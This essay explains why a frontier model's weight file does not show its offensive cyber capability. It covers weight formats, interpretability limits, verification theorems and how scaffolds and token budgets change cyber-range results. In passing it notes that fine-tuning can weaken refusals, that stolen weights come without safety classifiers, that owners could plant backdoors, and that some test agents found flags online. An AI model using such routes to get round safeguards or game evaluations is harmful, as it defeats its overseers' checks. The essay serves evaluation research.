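# Why a frontier AI model's weights do not show its offensive cyber capability

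## What is in a weight file, and what is offensive cyber capability?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a computer program that relies far more on numbers than on written instructions. Programmers write a fairly short piece of code that sets the order of the calculations. Training then automatically adjusts the numbers used in those calculations, in a long process that draws on enormous quantities of text. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. The developer stores the weights in a file, or in a set of files treated as one. Anyone with the file, the code and enough hardware can run the model and easily copy it.

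Some of these models are now good enough at computer security to help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of reports from developers that attackers, some with links to states, use AI models in their operations. Governments therefore have a practical reason to ask how dangerous a given model would be in a cyber operation. A rival state might obtain the model's weight file, by theft or by ordinary download, or the model's owner might let the rival's inspectors look at it. At present nobody can answer the question from the numbers in the file. The rival has to run the model and observe what it does, which takes far more equipment and skill than inspecting the file and can still give the wrong answer.

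States have long experience in assessing each other's weapons, but much of it is with objects that a satellite can photograph. Inspectors can count missile launchers without making the missiles less effective, and anyone with the right radar can measure a missile's range during a flight test. An attack on a computer network depends on a flaw that the defender has not noticed. Once the attacker demonstrates the flaw, the defender can repair it, so proving the capability also weakens it. States therefore keep such capabilities secret, and their rivals have little means of checking any claims about them. A model stays useful for longer than a stock of ready-made attacks, since it may find new flaws after defenders have repaired the old ones, but a convincing demonstration still gives away some information. A weight file is a definite object that inspectors could in principle count and measure,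 so it may seem to offer a way around this problem.

### The file

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for free download in April 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a description of the design along with the weights. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The download is 865 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4*, or a little over four bits per weight. DeepSeek saves space by rounding the great majority of the weights to a four-bit format, which has only sixteen different patterns. DeepSeek's download page lists dozens of pieces of 13.9 gigabytes each and a handful of small files.

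The large pieces use a format called safetensors. *Crate safetensors*, the documentation from Hugging Face, which hosts the download, divides such a file into three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is readable text that lists every tensor, a block of numbers in rows, columns and sometimes further dimensions. Each entry gives the tensor's name, the type of number in it, its shape, and the position of its bytes. For example, an entry for 16-bit numbers in a shape of 1 by 16 by 256 describes 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, packed without gaps.

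A weight file contains no instructions. *Safetensors*, a page from the project behind PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, describes the format as having "no executable content" and recommends it for that reason, since loading the file cannot set off a virus. The same property makes a weight file harder to inspect. An analyst can learn what ordinary malicious software does to a victim's machine by taking it apart and reading its commands, but a weight file has none to read.

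The instructions belong to the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations in which the program uses the weights. A small configuration file often records the architecture's main settings. A user's copy of the file for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at Hugging Face's *Rooc/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, has a few dozen short lines, with settings such as 61 layers and 7,168 numbers to represent each piece of text. It agrees with DeepSeek's paper on the main figures. The settings are no use without code that carries out the operations. We can only guess how far a thief could get with the weights alone. In an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor estimated that reconstruction would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design was. The same contributor thought it unrealistic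 that thieves would have only the weights, because they could probably steal important parts of the code as well.

The file also does not include the 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) on which DeepSeek trained the model, although that text shaped the weights. Developers who release weights often withhold other materials. For example, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found the weights for Mistral Large 3, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, but no training code, paper or datasheet. A weight file contains neither the tools an attacker would connect to the model nor a list of targets.

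### From one token to an agent

The easiest way to see what the weights do is to follow a single token through DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose the text so far is a few lines from a server's log, and the program has to produce the next token.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary, which has 129,280 entries.
2. That number selects one row from a large table of weights. The row is a list of 7,168 numbers, and from here on the list stands for the token. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four such lists side by side for every token, but one is enough to follow.)
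3. In the attention step, the program multiplies the list by several matrices of weights, uses the results to score earlier tokens for relevance, and mixes information from the high scorers into the list. The list for "version" can in this way take in the name of the software a few words back.
4. In the feed-forward step, a routing calculation chooses 6 out of 384 blocks of weights, which engineers call experts; one further expert works on every token. In outline, an expert turns the list *x* into *x* + W₂*f*(W₁*x*), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and *f* is a simple function that bends the numbers, for instance by pushing most negative ones towards zero. Without *f*, the two matrices would collapse into one and the expert could do nothing beyond a single multiplication.
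5. The program repeats the attention and feed-forward steps, with fresh weights each time, through all 61 layers. A last matrix then converts the list into 129,280 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. Software picks a token by these probabilities and adds it to the text.

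This computation is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers, from the first list to the last, are the model's activations. They exist only while the model runs, so the file contains none of them. The text also determines which weights the model uses, and only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion, about 3 per cent, act on any one token.

A forward pass yields one token, and a few thousand passes yield a few pages of text. Text alone cannot act on a network, so the model needs a scaffold. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the tools that developers attach to a model, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, together with the code that connects them. DeepSeek trained its model to request a tool in a fixed notation that gives the tool's name and its input values. The scaffold detects this notation in the output and runs the tool. If the model requests a scan of an address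 for open ports, for example, the scaffold runs the scanner and adds the result to the text that the next forward passes process. If the scan finds an outdated file server, the model may then request a search for known flaws in that version. A model running in this loop is called an agent, and over hundreds of rounds it may work through a long operation with no person choosing the steps.

The weights do not change during the operation. What the agent learns about its target is in the accumulated text, which can reach a million tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or in notes that the scaffold saves.

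### What counts as offensive cyber capability

An attack on a computer network usually has several stages. The attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is the input or small program that takes advantage of that flaw. After breaking into one machine, the attacker moves to others, often with stolen passwords, a step called lateral movement. The attacker has to link these steps into a chain that reaches the target machine.

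Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, defines a model as cyber-capable if, with a scaffold around it, it can find vulnerabilities, exploit them, move laterally and chain these steps together with tools. Similarly, offensive cyber capability is how well a model, running as an agent, finds and exploits vulnerabilities and carries an attack through a network. It is a matter of degree, and a model can be better at some stages than others. ExploitGym, one of the tests that Siddik lists, covers a single stage. The agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A high score does not show whether the agent could have found the flaw itself or could keep track of an attack across a network of fifty machines.

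The definition attributes the capability to a model running in a scaffold. The weight file does not contain the scaffold, so someone with only the file lacks part of what the definition describes.

Offensive cyber capability is separate from both willingness to attack and safeguards. A model that never touches another system unasked may still be very good at breaking in when asked. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with attacks, which changes the weights. They also surround models with classifiers, smaller programs that block suspicious requests and answers. Classifiers are not in the weight file, so someone who steals the file does not get them. Either safeguard can keep an attacker from getting help while the underlying skill remains. OpenAI therefore ran its most demanding cyber evaluation without the classifiers it uses in its products, according to Siddik.

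Real-world harm is even further removed, because it also depends on who uses the model, whom they target, and how well the victim has kept its software up to date. Bengio and colleagues observe that evidence on attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI. A low count of known attacks would therefore be weak evidence that a model is incapable of them.

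### Five levels of access

How much an inspector can find out depends on what the owner has shared or a thief has taken, and on the inspector's equipment. We can distinguish five levels of access.

With a *file listing*, the inspector sees the names, shapes and number types of the tensors, and the configuration file if there is one. This is enough to work out the model's size, its general design and roughly what hardware it needs. Mistral Large 4, released in November, has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more weights in total and slightly fewer active, but these figures don't show which model is better at hacking. Size is an unreliable guide to capability even among one company's models. In DeepSeek's internal tests, a new model with 284 billion weights beat an older one with 671 billion on most benchmarks, though it lost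 on one of the two programming tests. The revised DeepSeek-V4-Pro of August 2026 is 893 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). A listing would show that it had grown by 28 gigabytes, but not whether the company had improved its hacking.

*Static reading* means analyzing the weight values themselves without running any input through the model, so the inspector can see every weight but no activations. Examples include plotting how the weights are distributed, multiplying matrices together, and subtracting one model's weights from those of a closely related model. Much of this needs only an ordinary computer with a large disk, because the safetensors format lets a program load one tensor at a time.

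An inspector who can run *forward passes with activations* gives the model text and records the activations inside it. For example, the inspector could run code with a known flaw, then the repaired version, and compare the activations and which experts the model used. This requires a working implementation of the architecture and enough chips to hold hundreds of gigabytes in memory at once. The findings cover only the texts the inspector thought to try.

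In *full agent runs*, the inspector gives the model a scaffold, tools and a target, usually a simulated network called a cyber range, and counts its successes. This level measures the capability most directly, although the score can vary considerably with the scaffold and the computing budget. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. Bengio and colleagues point out that results depend on the chosen prompts and examples, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

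*Fine-tuning followed by runs* means training the model further on examples the inspector chooses, then testing it again. The training might weaken the model's refusals or give it practice at attacks. It doesn't have to be extensive. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. This level comes closest to what a determined user could get out of the file, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have added some of the skill that appears in the tests.

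The levels do not form a strict ladder. A customer who rents a closed model over the internet can put it in a scaffold and test it, within the provider's limits, without access to the weights. An inspector who has a complete copy of the file but no means of running it can only do static reading. The customer is therefore better placed to judge the model's hacking ability, even though the inspector has every number that training produced.

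## If the weights fix what a model does, why is the answer not readable?

A model's weights and architecture together determine the probability of every possible next token after every possible text. If one model can write a working exploit and another with the same architecture cannot, the difference must lie in their weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) starts from the fact that weights and architecture determine these probabilities and asks why researchers do not simply train a program to translate weights into an interpretation.

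Something can determine the answer to a question without anyone being able to work it out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. Nobody knows whether White can, because every known way of finding out requires searching far more games than is feasible.

An analyst can always get a model's output from its weight file by carrying out the forward pass, in theory even with pencil and paper. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights on each token, so at one multiplication a second, a single token would take about 1,500 years. This would still count as running the model. To read the answer from the file instead, the analyst needs a calculation on the weights that either takes less work than running the model or reveals something a reasonable number of runs would miss.

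### A network small enough to read

A small example network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden units, which compute the numbers *h*₁ and *h*₂ between input and output. Each unit uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first layer is the identity matrix, which passes each input to its own unit, so *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂). The last layer, or readout, has the weights (2, −1), so the output is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. The input (1, 0) gives 2 and the input (0, 1) gives −1. If a positive output means "attack", the network flags the first input but not the second.

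We can swap this network's hidden units in both layers, so that each unit keeps its readout weight, or we can swap the readout weights and leave the first layer unchanged.

| Network | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Readout | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Units swapped in both layers | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
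| Readout weights swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |

Swapping the units in both layers changes all six weights but not the output, while swapping only the readout changes two weights and reverses the verdict on both inputs. An inspector who judged the edits by how many weights had changed would wrongly conclude that the first had the larger effect. Looking at one layer at a time would not help either, since the two edited networks have the same readout but opposite outputs. The output depends on which unit feeds which readout weight, which can only be seen by reading both layers together.

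Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, gave the general form of the readout swap in November. They wanted to find out whether language models that read small networks follow the computation or only recognise familiar statistics. Their construction applies to any network of the form

*f*(*x*) = *W*φ(*g*(*x*)) + *b*,

where *g* is everything up to the last layer, φ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each number separately, *W* is the readout matrix and *b* is a list of constants. The edit replaces *W* with *WP*, where *P* is a permutation matrix, which puts the columns of *W* in a different order.

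The edit preserves every statistic of a single layer that does not depend on the order of the columns (their Proposition 1), and it leaves the other layers unchanged. The readout keeps the same entries, row lengths and singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The singular values stay the same because *PP*ᵀ is the identity, so (*WP*)(*WP*)ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ, and this product determines them. In the toy network, the readout weights still add up to 1 and their squares to 5.

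Swapping two units' readout weights does not change the function if both units are always zero or if they are duplicates of each other. Kumar and Najan therefore chose their swaps and checked them. In 24 tiny networks with eight hidden units each, the chosen swap changed the prediction on a median of 86.9 per cent of 10,000 random inputs. It changed no predictions in eight of 60 small image classifiers.

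The proposition also does not cover statistics that compare layers. In 19 of the 24 tiny networks, the sizes of the hidden units' incoming and outgoing weights matched better before the swap than after it. An analyst who checked this match could often have detected the rewiring, but the measure did not predict the networks' outputs. Atkinson had tried a similar edit in 2024, moving neurons without the weights that belonged to them.

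A language model's last step is also a linear readout, so the proposition should apply to it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the last matrix has 7,168 columns. Shuffling them at random would leave every order-free statistic of every layer unchanged, but it would almost certainly turn the model's output to gibberish. Such statistics therefore cannot prove that a model can hack, or even that it can write a sentence. They might still help distinguish between models that come out of ordinary training, which nobody has deliberately rewired. Experiments are needed to find out whether weight statistics can predict performance in that setting.

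### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A hidden layer of 10,000 units has 10,000! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 35,000 digits. Each ordering produces a different file but exactly the same function, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. In the toy network, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 would not change the output. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such symmetries and treats all the weight settings that encode one function as a single class.

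As a result, nobody can compile a directory of what each weight does that would apply across models. Suppose an analyst discovered that unit 4,012 in some layer of one model helped it recognise unsafe memory handling. In a separately trained model, unit 4,012 of the same layer would probably do something unrelated, even if that model had the same skill.

The arbitrary order of the units stops an analyst from looking things up by position, but not from working out what the units do. The analyst can sort the units by some property, or match units that behave alike in two networks. Han and colleagues describe algorithms that align separately trained networks well enough to merge them. The analyst can also use a method that ignores order from the start. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) proved in *On The Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* that predictors designed to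 respect reordering can still approximate any property of the function a network computes, including its accuracy on a task. Their result concerns what such a predictor could represent, and finding one for a frontier model is a separate problem.

Many units respond to several unrelated features, which makes the weights harder to read than reordering alone would. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a piece of code copying data without checking its length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

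A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a small network that had to represent five features using two numbers. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a number each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

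Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present with a strength of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81. Subtracting a little over 0.3 from each reading and then applying ReLU removes all the false signals. The scheme makes mistakes when several features occur at once, but if that rarely happens, representing five features imperfectly may be more useful than representing only two perfectly.

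Each of the two numbers in the pentagon carries part of nearly every feature, so it has no meaning of its own. Larger networks have far more room for this sort of packing. A list of 7,168 numbers has only 7,168 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the length of the list. A single weight in such a network may contribute to many features, and its contribution depends on the weights around it.

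*From Approximation to Emergence* identifies rare features as the natural candidates for superposition. Most text has nothing to do with exploiting a particular kind of memory error, so the features behind hacking skill are probably in superposition. This inference rests on toy models. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, but they are very unsure how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the assumption that a feature is a single direction, and if that assumption is wrong, finding the right directions will not be enough.

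### A claim about long runs

An analyst who could name every feature would still have only part of the answer. Offensive cyber capability is a success rate over many tasks, each of which involves a long series of forward passes. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³⁰ different 100-token prompts, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent's accumulated text can be thousands of times longer than such a prompt.

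Estimating a success rate doesn't require trying all of these texts. A hundred independent runs on a simulated network give an estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The runs produce the texts that matter, because the agent writes some of them and the simulated network supplies the rest. Someone who reads the weights without running the model has to arrive at the same average without seeing any of these texts. Establishing that *no* prompt would get the model to break in is much harder, because that claim covers all of the 10⁵³⁰ prompts and all the longer ones.

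The weights also determine only what the model does, while the results its tools return depend on the software the victim has installed. The analyst therefore has to predict what happens when the same function runs thousands of times, with replies from the target in between. Small differences between models can have large effects over many steps. Suppose an operation needs 50 consecutive correct steps, with no retries. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 8 per cent. To distinguish these models using only their weights, the analyst would have to detect a difference of four percentage points in the reliability of a single step. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes the effect less extreme.

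### What the theorems cover

People sometimes cite results from theoretical computer science to support the claim that networks are unreadable. The two cited most often are narrower than they first appear.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers whether a given ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. It argues that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

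The proof works by building a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of conditions on variables that are either 0 or 1, and each condition requires at least one of three terms to be 1. A single ReLU can check a condition on the terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)).

If all three terms are 0, *y* is 0. If one or more of them is 1, *y* is 1. The network adds up the *y*'s for all *n* conditions, and the total can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to determine what outputs an arbitrary ReLU network can produce would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed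 limit, because each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with *k* of them has up to 2ᵏ combinations to check.

The theorem is about the hardest possible networks, and Katz and colleagues showed that useful networks can be much easier to check. They tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the method did not need to check most of them. They proved, for example, that the system would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also describes a method that can take exponentially long in the worst case but does well in practice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

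These successes fall far short of verifying a frontier model. In one set of tests, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to a given input could alter a network's advice. Each check took between a second and four hours. The method could prove the same property for all inputs at once only on small networks, and Sälzer and Lange observe that no known algorithm for the problem scales to large networks. The properties are also much simpler than hacking skill. They concern one forward pass and can be written as inequalities between numbers. Nobody knows how to write "can take over a company's computer network" in that form.

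Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. The ability to attack a computer is one of these properties, and the proof is easy to adapt to it. One can attach to any program an attack tool that starts only when the program finishes. The combination can attack only if the program finishes, so a perfect detector of attack ability would also reveal which programs finish. Alan Turing had already proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program.

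*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. It treats the model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, but a language model on its own isn't one. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with a limited input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a model because one could in principle list every input and its output, though the list would be too long to write out in practice.

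The theorem becomes relevant when the model has outside memory. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that stored its outputs and supplied its next prompt. With suitable prompts, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. According to *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), a model can do this even without outside memory if it can keep generating text indefinitely. The theorem therefore applies to a model in a scaffold with unlimited memory and time.

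However, Schuurmans did not change the model's weights. The program that the combination ran was in the prompts and the memory, much as a laptop's programs are on its disk and not in its processor. The theorem means that no one can predict what every possible program would do on such a machine. It does not show that the weights of a particular model are unreadable, and a rival state wants to know about a particular model. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the more general use of the theorem. He concludes that it cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide, for example, whether a machine is safely contained. Even *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues for strong limits, notes that the theorem concerns a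 machine's behaviour over all inputs.

A rival's practical questions also come with a time limit. Whether an agent will reach a certain server within 1,000 rounds is decidable, because running the agent for 1,000 rounds gives the answer. The only remaining obstacle is the time and computing power the run requires.

Neither theorem explains why testing currently works better than inspection. Both apply to every procedure a computer can carry out, including running the model. If Rice's theorem ruled out a guaranteed verdict from reading a model's file, it would also rule out one from testing. Testers get useful results because they settle for less than a guarantee, and someone reading the weights could do the same.

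### Which part is principle and which is missing technique

Programmers routinely understand programs despite Rice's theorem. They study one program at a time, and they use tools that can err on the side of caution, such as a checker that rejects some harmless programs but never accepts a dangerous one. It also helps that people write software in separate parts with informative names. Training produces weights without names or documentation. The weights may still have an orderly structure that people could learn to recognise, but no theorem settles whether they do.

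There is some evidence that the structure will be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on very small networks trained to imitate logic gates, such as one that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers searched each network for circuits, which are subsets of its parts that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then for ways to interpret each circuit as logic. They found that several circuits and several interpretations could fit the same behaviour, and their counts were lower bounds because they could not search exhaustively. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants the one true account of how a network works. It is less serious for a rival who only wants to know how well the model performs, because explanations that predict the same behaviour give the same answer. But it matters to the rival too when explanations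 agree on the inputs that someone has checked and disagree on others.

Some of the obstacle is therefore a matter of principle. A model's success rate depends on the scaffold and the target, which are not in the weights file, so an inspector would have to specify both before the question had a definite answer. Statistics that ignore how the layers connect cannot guarantee anything about the function the network computes. Almost certainly, no fast method works on every network. This matters most if the owner has a reason to make the network hard to read, which they could do by, for instance, using cryptography to plant a backdoor.

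The remaining obstacle is that nobody yet has a reliable way to find out what all the features in a frontier model represent, to follow how the weights combine them, or to predict the outcome of a long operation with less computation than running one takes. No known theorem rules out such methods for the models that ordinary training produces, but nobody has proved that they exist. For some skills, there may be no accurate way to predict what the model will do that takes less computation than running it.

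## How much of a model's hacking ability depends on how it is run?

Nobody can test a set of weights by itself. A tester also has to choose a prompt, a scaffold, the tools, a token budget (the total amount of text that the agent may process before the software stops it), the number of attempts and a target. We can write the result as

success rate = *F*(weights, prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, attempts, target).

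The weight file supplies only the first of the seven items in the brackets. If the other six made little difference, hacking ability would be close to a property of the file, even if it were hard to read from it. Researchers can test how much the other six matter by keeping the weights fixed and changing one of them.

### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

Testers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text, the flag, by breaking a cipher, taking a program apart or exploiting a flaw. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at high-school level. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used 85 of them to test several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. In a scaffold based on the benchmark's own, GPT-4o could issue ten commands per challenge and saw only its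 last five commands, with 500 characters of each result. It solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt at each.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o its full history, installed tools it had tried to use, raised the limit to 30 turns, and had it write its reasoning before each command and a plan partway through. With five attempts at each challenge, the model now solved 79 of the 85, without any change to its weights.

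Their best version solved 81, using plans written by a stronger model, o1-preview. They also measured the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the best version | Challenges solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra tools installed | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 |
| Older method of extracting commands from the model's text | 73 |
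| GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Apart from the switch to a weaker model, no single change reduced the number of challenges solved by more than eight, whereas all the improvements together, including the extra attempts, had added 53. The improvements probably overlap. For example, a good plan reduces the number of turns a model needs, and extra turns let it recover from a bad plan.

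Formatting accounts for the loss of eight. The newer method made it easier for the model to write valid commands and to submit flags in the right form. Formatting was also a problem in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), which left GPT-4o-mini out of some settings because the model failed to produce the structured output that the test software required. A very low score in such a test may reflect the interface more than the model's knowledge of hacking.

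On InterCode, agents occasionally submitted the flag of a different challenge, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. That could have raised all the scores, but it does not easily explain why a better scaffold helped so much.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Developers do not always do it thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues note that third-party scaffolds have revealed more capability than pre-release tests had found. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a similar case from 2024. Meta had reported success rates on its CyberSecEval 2 test suite of 5 per cent for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, and 24 per cent for more advanced memory errors. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, redesigned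 the agent and raised the rates to 100 and 76 per cent.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried to close such gaps by offering prize money. They invited outside teams to enter AI agents in a March 2025 contest with 20 challenges, chosen so that Palisade's own older agent would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another only 17, so good elicitation does not always take long. Because the teams could choose their own models, the contest does not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the weights.

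Palisade's own entry was one of the agents with 19 solutions. It was an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a prompt for such contests. In a larger contest later that month, Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5 of 62 challenges, while the best AI agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to communicate with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. A tester who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model was poor at hacking.

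*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases from records of what agents did during tests. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10 per cent. Graders also counted refusals as failures. A developer's post-training can make a model work less well in scaffolds that other people have written, so someone who steals the weights without the developer's scaffold may get worse performance. Scores can also be too high, because some agents in hacking tests found the flags in online blogs, which a tester who looks only at the final score will mistake for skill.

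A scaffold can still make a large difference to a current model's performance, as an example from outside hacking shows. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness (another word for scaffold), which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent in a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the text the model works from. A rival who had Astra's weights but not those features might have measured a score much closer to 62.7 per cent than to 99.9.

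### A 32-step attack

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test one skill at a time. To test a longer operation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and must move across many machines.

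AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Every attempt used the same weights, the same target and a budget of 100 million tokens. The software picks each token partly at random, and a different choice early in an operation can change everything after it.

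Ten attempts are also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview's weights finished 6 of 10. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time.

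The newer checkpoint's results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, are better evidence that it had improved. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older checkpoint never did. But the older checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking that equipment.

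The two checkpoints share a name, and some people confused them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that some people who found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were describing the earlier checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. A spy who stole the earlier checkpoint and tested it perfectly would still have underestimated the model Anthropic had a few weeks later.

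### The token budget

No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have reported a zero success rate, even for weights that can finish the attack with a larger budget.

An agent uses the extra tokens to try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes. But a run of tens of millions of tokens is too long for a model to process at once, so AISI's scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. Without this feature, a larger budget might have made no difference.

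AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also reports that, on its shorter challenges, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, although it takes ten times as many extra tokens. About 8 per cent of the tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

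AISI converts these success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one slightly weaker model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. But the horizon clearly rises with the budget, and by enough to change a government's view of a model.

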